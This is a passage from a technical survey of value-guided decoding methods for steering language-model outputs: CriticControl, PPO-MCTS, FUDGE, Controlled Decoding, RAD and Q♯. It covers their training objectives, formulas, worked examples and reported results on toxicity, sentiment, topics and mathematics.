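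Here $s \oplus v$ is the prefix $s$ with token $v$ added. Tokens outside the top ten keep their base probabilities, and dividing by $V(s)$ puts the reweighted probabilities on the same scale. If the value is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, the formula is Bayes' rule for the next token, given that the finished text will have the attribute.

The formula has no adjustable steering strength. The better the critic rates the text so far, the less the formula can promote a token. If the prefix has a value of 0.9, even a perfect token gets a weight of only 1.11, while at 0.05 a token's weight can reach 20. A bad token's weight can fall to nearly zero in either case.

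Kim and colleagues examined which words the critic promoted most. For politics, the critic made "terrorism" about 1.5 times as probable and also promoted "crime" and "guns". For science, it promoted "immune" and penalized "felt" and "depressed". The toxicity critic made insults less probable, as expected, but it also promoted "sci", "application" and "apps". Kim and colleagues suggest that factual text leaves less room for aggressive remarks. If so, toxicity falls partly because the subject changes, which a reward based only on toxicity does not penalize.

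### Model size, unseen topics and a tuned base model

In the topic experiment, people judged whether each text was relevant to its topic. Each model generated 140 texts, from 20 prompts for each of the seven training topics. The unguided result comes from Yang and Klein's earlier evaluation.

| Setup | Share on topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, no guide | 0.16 | 14.06 |
| CriticControl, GPT-2 Small | 0.85 | 16.88 |
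| CriticControl, GPT-2 Medium | 0.89 | 17.19 |
| CriticControl, GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 17.58 |
| CriticControl, GPT-2 XL | 0.94 | 17.69 |
| CriticControl, unseen topics | 0.73 | 17.55 |

Success rises with the size of the base model, from 0.85 to 0.94 overall. The individual steps are small (Large and XL differ by about three texts), and only the overall rise is unlikely to be chance. Some of this rise may come from the critic rather than the base model. Kim and colleagues liken the critic to PPLM's small steering layer, and if it takes the base model's internal states as input, a larger model gives it more information.

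The unseen topics included food, cars, sports and music. Kim and colleagues credit the 0.73 result to their general-purpose reward model, which can score relevance to any topic. But the reward model is not used during generation, and the critic was trained on only seven topics, so the critic must have learned something about relevance that carries over to new ones.

In the sentiment experiment, CriticControl raised the share of positive reviews from 0.57 to 0.90. Tuning GPT-2 Medium with PPO gave 0.94. Adding the critic to the tuned model raised the share to 0.99 but lowered the grammar score from 0.84 to 0.80. The critic can therefore add to reinforcement learning as well as replace it.

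These sentiment figures are less reliable because the classifier that judged the texts was also the reward model. Human judges saw a much smaller effect. They compared 200 samples from CriticControl and the unguided model, and found CriticControl's more positive in 41% of cases and the unguided model's in 36%. They also preferred the unguided model's fluency, by 44% to 38%.

The main limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge is that the base model has to explore by generating the critic's training texts, which they consider too compute-intensive for models of GPT-3's size and above. They suggest offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing data, as a possible solution.

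The version published in the Findings of ACL in July 2023 keeps the method and results of the December 2022 preprint. It adds the values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the analysis of promoted words and a fuller discussion of limitations. Kim and colleagues also describe control over unseen topics more cautiously than in the preprint, where they claimed it was almost complete.

### Reusing the value network from PPO

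PPO trains a value network alongside the language model, and developers usually discard it after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) keep it to guide decoding in *Don't throw away your value model!*. Their base model is the PPO-tuned model, and the value network already estimates how its unfinished texts will turn out.

Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores several continuations before committing to each token. It builds a tree of possible prefixes by repeating four steps:

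1. Starting from the current prefix, follow the most promising branches to a prefix that the search has not yet explored.
2. Add the base model's k most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. Score the prefix with the value network.
4. Update the average values and visit counts along the path.

In the first step, the search picks the token $a$ that maximizes:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s \oplus a)}$$

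$Q$ is the estimated value of choosing that token, $N$ counts visits to a prefix, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favours tokens to which the base model assigns high probability but which the search has rarely tried. After a fixed number of rounds, the method samples the next token, favouring those with the most visits.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues tested the method on negative prompts that the model had to continue positively. The PPO-tuned model succeeded 52.4% of the time alone and 86.7% with the search. Human judges also found the continuations with search more positive, but less relevant to the prompt. On toxicity prompts, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.124. For a chatbot trained on human preferences, the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75.

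A simpler version without the search is closer to CriticControl. It scores the ten most probable tokens with the value network and samples one according to the scores. This version reached 62.5% on positive sentiment, with much worse fluency, and lowered the average reward on the chatbot task to 0.89. It isn't a fair test of CriticControl's rule, because it uses the base model's probabilities only to choose the ten candidates, whereas CriticControl also multiplies by them.

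The comparison also overstates the benefit of search. With ten rounds of search per token and no increase in temperature, PPO-MCTS reached 67.3%, only about five points above the simpler version. Raising the temperature of the base model's probabilities inside the search increased the score to 84.2% with the same number of rounds.

Training the value network made a smaller difference. When Liu, Cohen and colleagues replaced it with the original reward model, which was not trained to score unfinished text, the search still reached 81.0%. Much longer PPO training without search reached 86.3%, but with worse perplexity.

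A value network left over from PPO training also cannot directly replace CriticControl's critic. PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward for drifting from the original model, and many implementations rescale the rewards. The resulting values can be negative or on an unknown scale, so their ratio is not a meaningful weight.

Some newer algorithms, such as GRPO and leave-one-out PPO, do not use a value network, so there is none to reuse (*Putting the Value Back in RL*, 2025). Developers can still train one separately, as *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) does to guide a PPO-tuned reasoning model.

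### Critics for larger models

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, return to a frozen base model. They argue that PPO's critic has a difficult job because the language model keeps changing while the critic learns to predict its results. A frozen model gives the critic a fixed target. They train it much as Kim and colleagues do, but use the exponential of the value as the weight:

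$$\tilde p(v \mid s) \;\propto\; p(v \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,V(s \oplus v)\big)$$

This also works for negative values, and $\beta$ adjusts the steering strength. Tokens outside the candidate set get the weight for the candidates' average value.

When a 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, this method won 60% of comparisons against PPO and 57% against PPO-MCTS, and almost tied with best-of-128. The comparison with PPO-MCTS used equal computation at inference, but this limited PPO-MCTS to 11 rounds per token, compared with the 50 that Liu, Cohen and colleagues used for sentiment.

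An experiment by Han and colleagues is relevant to Kim and colleagues' worry about the resources exploration requires. Han and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 requests that required a home-search tool, and trained a 1-billion-parameter critic on whether each response succeeded. Using this critic to reweight GPT-3.5's top five tokens raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt included a worked example. At least for a narrow task, a critic can learn from a manageable number of samples, even when they come from a large model.

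Training the critic on more samples still helps. Han and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy by comparing its estimates with the average reward of ten completions of each prefix. When they increased the training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the critic's mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the steered model's reward rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

Kim and colleagues proposed speeding up generation with an *action-value* critic, which predicts the value of every possible next token at once instead of scoring each candidate separately. Han and colleagues found this critic hard to train because it has to learn values for the whole vocabulary.

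Recent critics also guide longer steps in mathematics and software engineering. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes methods that sample several actions and take the one with the highest value. In theory, this improves on the unguided model if the critic's values are correct.

Critics for long reasoning often fall short of that. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested how well a PPO critic could tell successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same problem. After 1,024 tokens, the critic ranked the successful attempt higher only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. From 4,096 tokens on, it did so 84% of the time. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which a PPO critic predicts a rise in value where repeated sampling shows a fall, or the reverse. With CriticControl's rule, such an error would make a harmful token more probable.

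## Prefix scorers trained to predict the final reward

Like CriticControl's critic, a prefix scorer predicts the final reward from an unfinished text, but it usually learns to do so by supervised learning. Labels and rewards are given only to finished texts, so a developer has to choose which texts to train on and what target value to give each prefix. Mudgal and colleagues tested two ways of making these choices for Controlled Decoding, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q.

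| Method | Training text | Target for each prefix | Weight on a candidate token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Base-model samples or labelled human text | Attribute of the finished text, 0 or 1 | Score |
| CD-FUDGE | Base-model samples | Reward of the finished sample | exp(λ × score) |
| CD-Q | Any responses with rewards | Average predicted value over next tokens | exp(λ × score) |
| RAD | Human-labelled text | Label of the finished text, 0 to 1 | exp(β × score) |

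### FUDGE: every prefix gets the final label

Yang and Klein start with finished texts marked 1 if they have the attribute and 0 if they don't. A text of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ training examples, one for each prefix, all with the label of the whole text. With binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, a text with label $a$ contributes:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[a\log B(x_{1:i}) + (1-a)\log\big(1-B(x_{1:i})\big)\Big]$$

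Here $B(x_{1:i})$ is the classifier's output for the first $i$ tokens. The label is hard to predict from a short prefix such as "The film was", which begins both good and bad reviews. Over many texts, however, the loss is lowest when the output equals the fraction of texts starting with that prefix that have the attribute, which is 0.40 in the film example. For rhymes and topics, Yang and Klein instead use noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to distinguish true examples from random ones.

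Bayes' rule then turns the classifier into a steering rule:

$$P(v \mid s, a) \;\propto\; p(v \mid s)\,P(a \mid s \oplus v)$$

The classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, even if the text so far does not. In one poetry example, the model had to end a line with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. Writing "clear" right after the seventh syllable would have put the rhyme too early, so the model wrote "pretty" first and then "clear".

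For the poetry task, Yang and Klein trained predictors on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Medium, even though these contained essentially no correct couplets. They used separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings; a single predictor for all three would have had almost no positive examples. They then added the three log-probabilities to the base model's logits. FUDGE completed 44% of Shakespeare's couplets correctly by an automatic check, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium and none for the unsteered model.

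For a translation task, Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's formality classifier on human-written sentences about entertainment and music, then used it to steer a Spanish-to-English model. Average formality rose from 0.41 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, stayed at about 22. Rewriting the translations with a separate style-transfer model raised formality to 0.97 but cut BLEU to 9.6. FUDGE preserved the meaning far better but raised formality only modestly.

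Bayes' rule applies exactly only if the classifier gives the right probabilities for the base model's own completions. A classifier trained on human text may not, because formal sentences written by people may develop differently from the translation model's.

Yang and Klein leave out an adjustable steering strength on purpose. Multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant would be easy, they note, but the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. Their topic experiment nevertheless has something close to one. It represents a topic by a list of $N$ words and adds the following to each candidate's logit:

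$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P(w_j \text{ appears later} \mid s \oplus v)$$

The reasoning is that a text on the topic should contain some of the words but not all of them. Yang and Klein set $\lambda$, the number of these words the text is meant to contain, to 4 after trying the method on a separate topic. A higher $\lambda$ would steer the text more strongly toward the topic.

### CD-FUDGE: regression on sampled completions

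CD-FUDGE keeps the idea of labelling every prefix with the outcome but replaces the yes-or-no label with a reward, which can be any number. The base model completes a prompt $x$, a reward model scores the response $y$, and the scorer $V_\theta$ learns to predict that reward from every prefix:

$$L_F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big(V_\theta(x, y_{1:t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2, \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)$$

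The true value of a prefix is the average reward over all its completions, but each training example gives the reward of only one. Training with squared error still works because the number that minimizes squared error over many samples is their mean. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss is, on average, the same as the gradient from training on the true values. Under further conditions on the shape of the loss, which are hard to verify for a neural network, training converges to the best available scorer.

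The proof requires that the responses come from the base model. If they come from another source, the scorer learns the average reward of that source's completions.

As in critic training, single outcomes are noisy. In the film example, the true value is 0.40 but every label is 0 or 1, so the scorer needs many samples with similar prefixes to average out the noise.

### CD-Q: averaging over the next token

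CD-Q reduces the noise by using a property of the value function. If the text is not finished, the value of a prefix equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This is a *Bellman equation*, and CD-Q turns it into a training target:

$$L_Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big(V_\theta(s_t) - v_t\big)^2, \qquad v_t = \begin{cases}\sum_{z} p(z \mid s_t)\,V_\theta(s_t \oplus z) & \text{if the text continues}\\ r(x,y) & \text{if it has ended}\end{cases}$$

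Here $s_t$ is the prompt followed by the first $t$ tokens of the response. Training treats the target $v_t$ as a fixed number, although the scorer produced it, so that the estimate moves toward the target rather than the reverse. Mudgal and colleagues took the idea from the deep Q-network, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games.

If the scorer has the right values for the three possible next words in the film example, the target for "The film was" is 0.40, whichever word comes next in the training text. CriticControl's temporal-difference error would use only that word, and CD-FUDGE's target would be the reward of the whole text.

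CD-Q can therefore learn from *off-policy* data, meaning responses that the base model didn't write. The base model must still supply next-token probabilities during training, but it doesn't have to generate responses. A company with a large archive of rated conversations could train the scorer on it directly, though the scorer will be less reliable on prefixes unlike any in the archive.

The drawback, shared by critics trained on one-step errors, is that information from the final reward works back slowly through the scorer's own estimates. Mudgal and colleagues cite a proof of convergence for a modified version of the procedure, but they trained the simple version. In practice, CD-Q predicted response length with much less noise than CD-FUDGE, and this lower noise matters most when the scorer chooses among whole blocks of text.

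### RAD: human text with human labels

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) train the scorer on text that people have labelled, without using the base model's samples or probabilities. They replace GPT-2 Small's output layer with one that produces a single number, then tune the model on the labelled text. For toxicity, they use 2 million online comments with labels between 0 and 1. For sentiment, they use millions of Amazon reviews and then a smaller set of film reviews.

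Every prefix again gets the label of the whole text, $\hat r$, but later prefixes count for more. For a text of $l$ tokens, with prediction $r_t$ after token $t$:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

In a 20-token comment, the full text has 20 times the weight of the first token, and the second half accounts for 74% of the loss. This is sensible because it is hard to tell from the opening word whether a comment is toxic. Deng and Raffel still include the early prefixes so that the scorer captures where a text is heading as well as what it already contains.

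Because the formula divides by $l(l+1)/2$, the weights for each text add up to one, so a given opening counts for less when the text is long. A 10-token comment has almost four times as much influence on the score of a shared opening as a 20-token comment. If short comments are more toxic than long ones that begin the same way, the scorer will overestimate the toxicity of the opening. CD-FUDGE's loss gives short and long comments the same weight at a shared opening.

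At each step, RAD takes the base model's $k$ most probable tokens, scores the prefix with each one added, and samples from:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(z + \beta\rho)$$

Here $z$ contains the candidates' logits and $\rho$ their scores. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, $\beta$ has to be large. Deng and Raffel use values from 10 to 300 to detoxify GPT-2 Large. At $\beta = 50$, a difference of 0.1 in score changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of about 150.

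RAD's score estimates how texts written by people turn out, and the base model's texts may turn out differently. For example, GPT-2 might usually write a harmless continuation of an opening that commenters usually follow with an insult. But a developer with a labelled dataset can train the scorer without generating any text or having a reward model.

### The Controlled Decoding theorem

Controlled Decoding uses a CD-FUDGE or CD-Q scorer in the same tokenwise rule:

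$$\tilde p(v \mid s) \;\propto\; p(v \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\lambda V(s \oplus v)\big)$$

The steering strength $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in CriticControl's training. RAD's rule has the same form, but Mudgal and colleagues also prove which objective theirs solves. They define the *advantage* of a policy $\pi$ as the amount by which its next token raises the expected reward, if the base model writes everything afterwards:

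$$A(s;\pi) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,V(s \oplus v) - V(s)$$

The base model's own advantage is zero. The objective for each prefix rewards advantage and penalizes drift in the next-token distribution:

$$J_\lambda(s;\pi) = \lambda A(s;\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The theorem states that, if $V$ is the exact value function, the rule above is the only policy that maximizes $J_\lambda$. The proof is short. Let $q$ be the distribution that the rule produces, and $Z$ the sum that normalizes it. Combining the two terms of the objective gives:

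$$J_\lambda(s;\pi) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) + \log Z - \lambda V(s)$$

Only the KL divergence depends on $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = q$, so $q$ is the best policy.

For the film review at $\lambda = 2$, the rule gives "dull" a probability of 0.29, "great" 0.57 and "long" 0.14. The expected reward rises from 0.40 to 0.56, and the drift is 0.16. Any other choice of probabilities for these three words would give a lower value of $J_\lambda$.

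The theorem covers one token at a time. Its value function assumes that the base model will write the rest of the response, even though the steered model will write it. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their problem more restrictive than that of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of tuning chat models on people's preferences. RLHF weighs reward against drift from the base model over complete responses. *Drift* (2025) credits the closed-form solution of that objective to Korbak and colleagues. *EXACT* (2026) shows that this solution, like the tokenwise one, is unique because the objective is strictly concave.

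Later papers often don't state the difference clearly. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* starts from the sequence-level objective and writes its solution as the tokenwise rule with a value function in the exponent, which is correct if the value function is the optimal one for that objective. *Collab* (2025) points out that the optimal function is unavailable in practice, and that Controlled Decoding and similar methods approximate it.

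### Changing the target to match the full objective

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, train a scorer for the sequence-level objective itself. It needs a different average, which researchers call the *soft value*:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\exp(\lambda\, r(s,y))\big]$$

The average is still over the base model's completions, so the scorer can be trained with supervised learning. But the exponential gives rare, high-reward completions much more influence than they have on an ordinary mean.

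Zhou and colleagues show why this matters with a model that first goes left or right. Left always earns a reward of 0.1. After going right, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.05. Controlled Decoding therefore scores left higher. But if the model went right, its next choice would also be steered, so it would almost always pick the branch that earns 1.

Suppose the base model goes left half the time and right half the time. At $\lambda = 10$, Controlled Decoding goes left 62% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.44. At $\lambda = 100$, it goes left 99% of the time and the average reward falls to 0.11, so stronger steering lowers the reward. With the soft value, the model goes right more than 99% of the time at either strength, and its average reward is close to 1.

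Q♯ learns the whole distribution of rewards for each prefix, and the soft value for any $\lambda$ can be computed from it. On mathematics problems the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the scorer only has to learn the probability $P$ of a correct answer, as a FUDGE classifier would. The weight on a token is then $1 - P + P\exp(\lambda)$.

In Q♯, the steered model writes each training text up to a random point, and the base model finishes it. The scorer therefore trains on steered prefixes, unlike CriticControl's critic, but its targets are still averages over the base model's completions.

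In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered 8-billion-parameter Llama models with a 1-billion-parameter scorer, once with each target. GSM8K is the arithmetic test from the proxy-tuning experiments, and MATH contains competition problems. Accuracy is in percent.

| Base model and test | No guide | Expected reward | Soft value | KL, expected reward | KL, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
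| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Accuracy gains over the expected-reward target are small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points, but drift falls by at least half in every row. Some of the improvement may come from the other changes in training. On separate validation problems, replacing the distributional loss with squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and a second round of data collection added about one point on each. Training on a single prefix per completion, instead of every prefix after the switch to the base model, lowered accuracy by 1.8 and 2.9 points respectively, which supports FUDGE's practice of labelling every prefix.

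The choice of target made little difference on another task, in which the model had to find a path through a graph with several branches from a central point. After ordinary pretraining, the model picked the first step at random. Q♯ and Controlled Decoding, which use a separate scorer, both brought accuracy close to 100%. Several methods that change the model's weights, including REINFORCE and direct preference optimization (DPO), never did better than guessing.

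*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* keeps CD-FUDGE's squared error but retrains the scorer on text from the steered model. In the first round, the base model writes four responses to each prompt and the scorer learns from their rewards. In the second, the steered model writes the responses. The scorer therefore learns what reward to expect if steering continues, so in the left-or-right example it would learn that going right leads to a high reward. Unlike the soft value, this estimate doesn't account for how far the steered model must drift from the base model to get that reward.

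The second round helped more on dialogue than on summaries. On dialogue, average reward rose from 2.8 after the first round to 3.1 after the second, compared with about 2.7 for a scorer trained with the CD-FUDGE method. On summaries, it rose only from 4.25 to 4.3, while the CD-FUDGE scorer reached 4.05. In the same summary experiment, ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, reached 3.55, against 3.2 without steering, so most of the improvement came from training a scorer on prefixes at all. In these experiments, the choice was among blocks of text, not single tokens.

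A developer can also change the reward instead of the scorer's target. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) does this for Controlled Decoding and ARGS and proves an upper limit on the drift. The limit grows in proportion to both the steering strength and the response length, so it is loose for long responses.

### Using one scorer on other base models

The value of a prefix depends on the model that completes it, so a scorer trained for one base model should be somewhat wrong for another. Mudgal and colleagues tested how much this matters by training CD-Q scorers for the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, PaLM 2-XXS, and applying them to larger ones without retraining. A scorer for response length steered PaLM 2-S, and one for helpfulness and harmlessness steered PaLM 2-XS. Both did about as well as best-of-K, the strongest alternative in the comparison. The larger models'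 responses surely had different expected rewards, but steering only requires the scorer to rank possible continuations in roughly the right order.

The helpfulness scorer also worked on a version of the base model already tuned on preferences with DPO. The scorer and DPO together, choosing among 8 sampled blocks at a time, matched what the scorer achieved on the original model with 32. DPO and the scorer each contributed half of the total drift.

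*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* found similar transfer among Llama models. A scorer trained on responses from a 3B model raised that model's average reward by 11.8 points, a 1B model's by 11.5 and an 8B model's by 12.8.

A scorer trained for a different model can even do better. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* tested scorers against jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. It compared one scorer trained on responses from Llama 3 with another trained on responses from an uncensored version of it. Llama 3 gave safe responses 92.9% of the time without steering, 96.1% with its own scorer and 97.5% with the uncensored model's. The gap between the scorers is only about three responses, since the test used 200 prompts. The paper plausibly attributes it to the uncensored model's wider range of responses, which includes more bad ones for the scorer to learn from.

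Transfer between model families is less certain. Deng and Raffel applied their GPT-2 Small toxicity scorer to LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. At $\beta = 200$ and $k = 20$, it reduced the average maximum toxicity of LLaMA 65B by 42%, from 0.337 to 0.197. For GPT-2 Large the drop was 70%, from 0.384 to 0.114. Deng and Raffel suspect that the scores are distorted because LLaMA's tokenizer divides words differently from GPT-2's, which gives the scorer token sequences unlike those it was trained on. They recommend a small scorer from the same family as the base model.

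### Combining several rewards

Separate scorers let a developer pursue several goals at once and change their weights without retraining. Adding the weighted scores is exactly right for scorers that predict expected reward, because the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their expected values, however the rewards are related.

FUDGE adds log-probabilities, which requires the stronger assumption that the attributes are independent given the prefix. Suppose two classifiers detect nearly the same attribute and each gives it a probability of 0.5. The probability that both hold is close to 0.5, but adding the logs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.25. Metre and rhyme are probably close enough to independent, but words on the same topic are not, as Yang and Klein concede. Soft values have a similar problem, because the logarithm of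 an average does not split into a separate term for each reward unless the rewards are independent.

Mudgal and colleagues combined scorers for helpfulness and length, using CD-FUDGE to choose among blocks. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made the responses longer, a common side effect of preference rewards. Adding a negative weight on length brought the responses back to normal length, but they then beat the base model's less often, so part of the apparent gain in quality had come from length.

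## When the three rules give the same answer and when they do not

Expert pairs, critics and prefix scorers learn from different data, but their formulas can all be related to one probability. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the finished text has the wanted attribute when the base model completes the prefix $s$, and let $q_v$ be the same probability after token $v$ is appended to $s$. FUDGE multiplies the base probability of $v$ by $q_v$. CriticControl multiplies it by $q_v/q(s)$, if the critic is exact and the discount is ignored. Controlled Decoding multiplies it by $\exp(\lambda q_v)$, if the reward is 1 for a text with the attribute and 0 otherwise. DExperts does not estimate $q$, but with ideal experts its weight also depends on $q$.

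### From expert probabilities to odds

An ideal expert would write exactly as the base model does in the texts that end up with the attribute, and an ideal anti-expert as it does in all the others. Bayes' rule gives their next-token probabilities:

$$p^{+}(v \mid s) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{q_v}{q(s)}, \qquad p^{-}(v \mid s) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{1-q_v}{1-q(s)}$$

Dividing the first by the second removes the base probability:

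$$\frac{p^{+}(v \mid s)}{p^{-}(v \mid s)} = \frac{q_v/(1-q_v)}{q(s)/(1-q(s))}$$

The expression $q/(1-q)$ is the *odds* of the attribute, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The ratio is the factor by which a token changes these odds. Its denominator is the same for every candidate and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so DExperts with ideal experts weights each token by the resulting odds raised to the power $\alpha$.

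The formula for $p^{+}$ is also FUDGE's rule, so an ideal expert would produce FUDGE's distribution without a base model or an anti-expert. Real experts fall short of this because, as Yang and Klein point out, it is difficult to separate the attribute from the other differences between the tuning data and the base model's text.

### A worked example

Suppose the prefix is "The hotel was", the goal is a positive review, and the base model gives "cheap", "clean" and "lovely" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance of a positive review is 0.4 after "cheap", 0.8 after "clean" and 0.9 after "lovely". The last column shows the chance of a positive review if the base model writes everything after the steered word.

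| Rule | cheap | clean | lovely | Chance of a positive review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| FUDGE, or CriticControl on every token | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| DExperts, α = 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Controlled Decoding, λ = 5 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

For DExperts, the odds are 0.67, 4 and 9. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.33, 1.2 and 1.8, and dividing each by their total, 3.33, gives the DExperts row in the table.

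FUDGE and CriticControl give the same probabilities here because CriticControl divides every token's weight by the same number, 0.62. The division matters only because CriticControl does not reweight most of the vocabulary. If it reweighted "cheap" and "clean" but not "lovely", their probabilities would be 0.35, 0.43 and 0.22. Without the division, they would be 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so "lovely" would gain probability only because the critic had not scored it.

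The effect is much larger when the attribute is rare. Suppose the ten scored tokens hold 90% of the base probability and each has a value of 0.05. Without the denominator, their combined share would fall to 31%, and the unscored tail would hold the other 69%. Kim and colleagues keep the denominator to prevent this. If a decoder samples only from the ten scored tokens, the denominator cancels again.

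Much of the difference between the rows comes from steering strength. Controlled Decoding at $\lambda = 1.6$ gives 0.33, 0.38 and 0.29, almost the same as FUDGE, and DExperts at $\alpha = 0.38$ gives 0.31, 0.36 and 0.33. These settings, $\lambda = 1/q$ and $\alpha = 1 - q$ at $q = 0.62$, make the three rules' logit adjustments change at the same rate as $q$ varies near that value. The match is close when the candidates have similar values of $q$, as they probably do for most tokens. But no fixed setting stays matched for a whole response, because $q$ changes as the text grows.

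### Rare attributes and common ones

The rules differ most when the attribute is already very likely. The table below shows how many times more weight the better of two tokens gets when their values of $q$ differ by one percentage point.

| Values of q | FUDGE | DExperts, α = 1 | Controlled Decoding, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.05 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
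| 0.98 and 0.99 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 1.05 |

When the attribute is rare, its odds and probability are nearly equal, so FUDGE and DExperts at $\alpha = 1$ nearly agree. In detoxification, the desired attribute, non-toxicity, is usually common, because most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless. FUDGE then gives a token with a 1% risk of toxicity almost the same weight as one with a 2% risk, while an ideal expert and anti-expert would give the safer token about twice the weight.

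The odds are the product of $q$, which comes from the expert, and $1/(1-q)$, which comes from the anti-expert. The expert should therefore matter most when the attribute is rare, and the anti-expert when it is common. Liu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. An anti-expert alone removed much of GPT-2's toxicity but rarely turned negative prompts positive. A positive expert alone did better on those prompts than the expert and anti-expert together. This evidence is only suggestive, because real experts are not ideal and the steering strengths differed.

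### The optimum for whole responses

FUDGE's weak push at high values of $q$ looks like a defect, but it is exactly right if the classifier is accurate and steers every later token too. The reason lies in the sequence-level objective, whose solution multiplies the base probability of a complete response with reward $r$ by $\exp(\lambda r)$. To find the next-token probabilities, add up the responses that begin with each candidate:

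$$\pi^*(v \mid s) \;\propto\; p(v \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid s \oplus v)}\big[\exp(\lambda\, r(s \oplus v, y))\big]$$

The weight is an average of exponentiated rewards. Controlled Decoding instead takes the exponential of the average reward, which is smaller when the reward is uncertain and equal otherwise.

FUDGE's rule follows when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the finished text has the attribute and $\lambda = 1$. The exponential cancels the logarithm, leaving the average $q_v$. If every finished text either clearly has the attribute or clearly lacks it, an exact FUDGE classifier produces only texts that have it. The total drift is then $\log(1/q)$ for the starting prefix, or 0.48 in the hotel example, and no method that guarantees the attribute can drift less. NADO, the method in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (2022),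 also starts from a yes-or-no test on complete texts. It trains an auxiliary model to approximate the token-level guidance, because computing that guidance exactly is intractable.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the sequence-level weight is $1 + q_v(e^{\lambda} - 1)$, which Q♯ uses. At $\lambda = 5$, the hotel probabilities are 0.32, 0.39 and 0.29, the same as FUDGE's to two decimals, and a larger $\lambda$ only brings them closer. Controlled Decoding at the same $\lambda$ raises "lovely" to 0.47. Its value function scores each word as if the base model will write the rest, so the whole improvement has to come from the current word. The sequence-level optimum can leave more probability on "cheap" because later steering can still make a review that begins that way positive.

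Controlled Decoding and FUDGE can rank tokens differently even when the reward is logarithmic. Mudgal and colleagues use a classifier's log-probability as their reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, so their scorer learns the average of the logarithms, whereas FUDGE uses the logarithm of the average. Suppose one token leads to two equally likely responses that the classifier rates 0.9 and 0.1, and another leads only to responses rated 0.45. FUDGE scores the first token higher because its average rating is 0.50. Controlled Decoding scores the second higher because averaging the logarithms gives the first token the same score as a token whose responses are all rated 0.30.

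The two kinds of average agree when steering is gentle. For small $\lambda$, the soft value, which is the logarithm of the sequence-level weight divided by $\lambda$, is approximately:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) \approx V(s) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(r \mid s)$$

The second term is the variance of the reward over the base model's completions. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) makes a similar expansion for image diffusion models and finds that the ordinary and soft values give the same guidance to leading order in the size of the reward.

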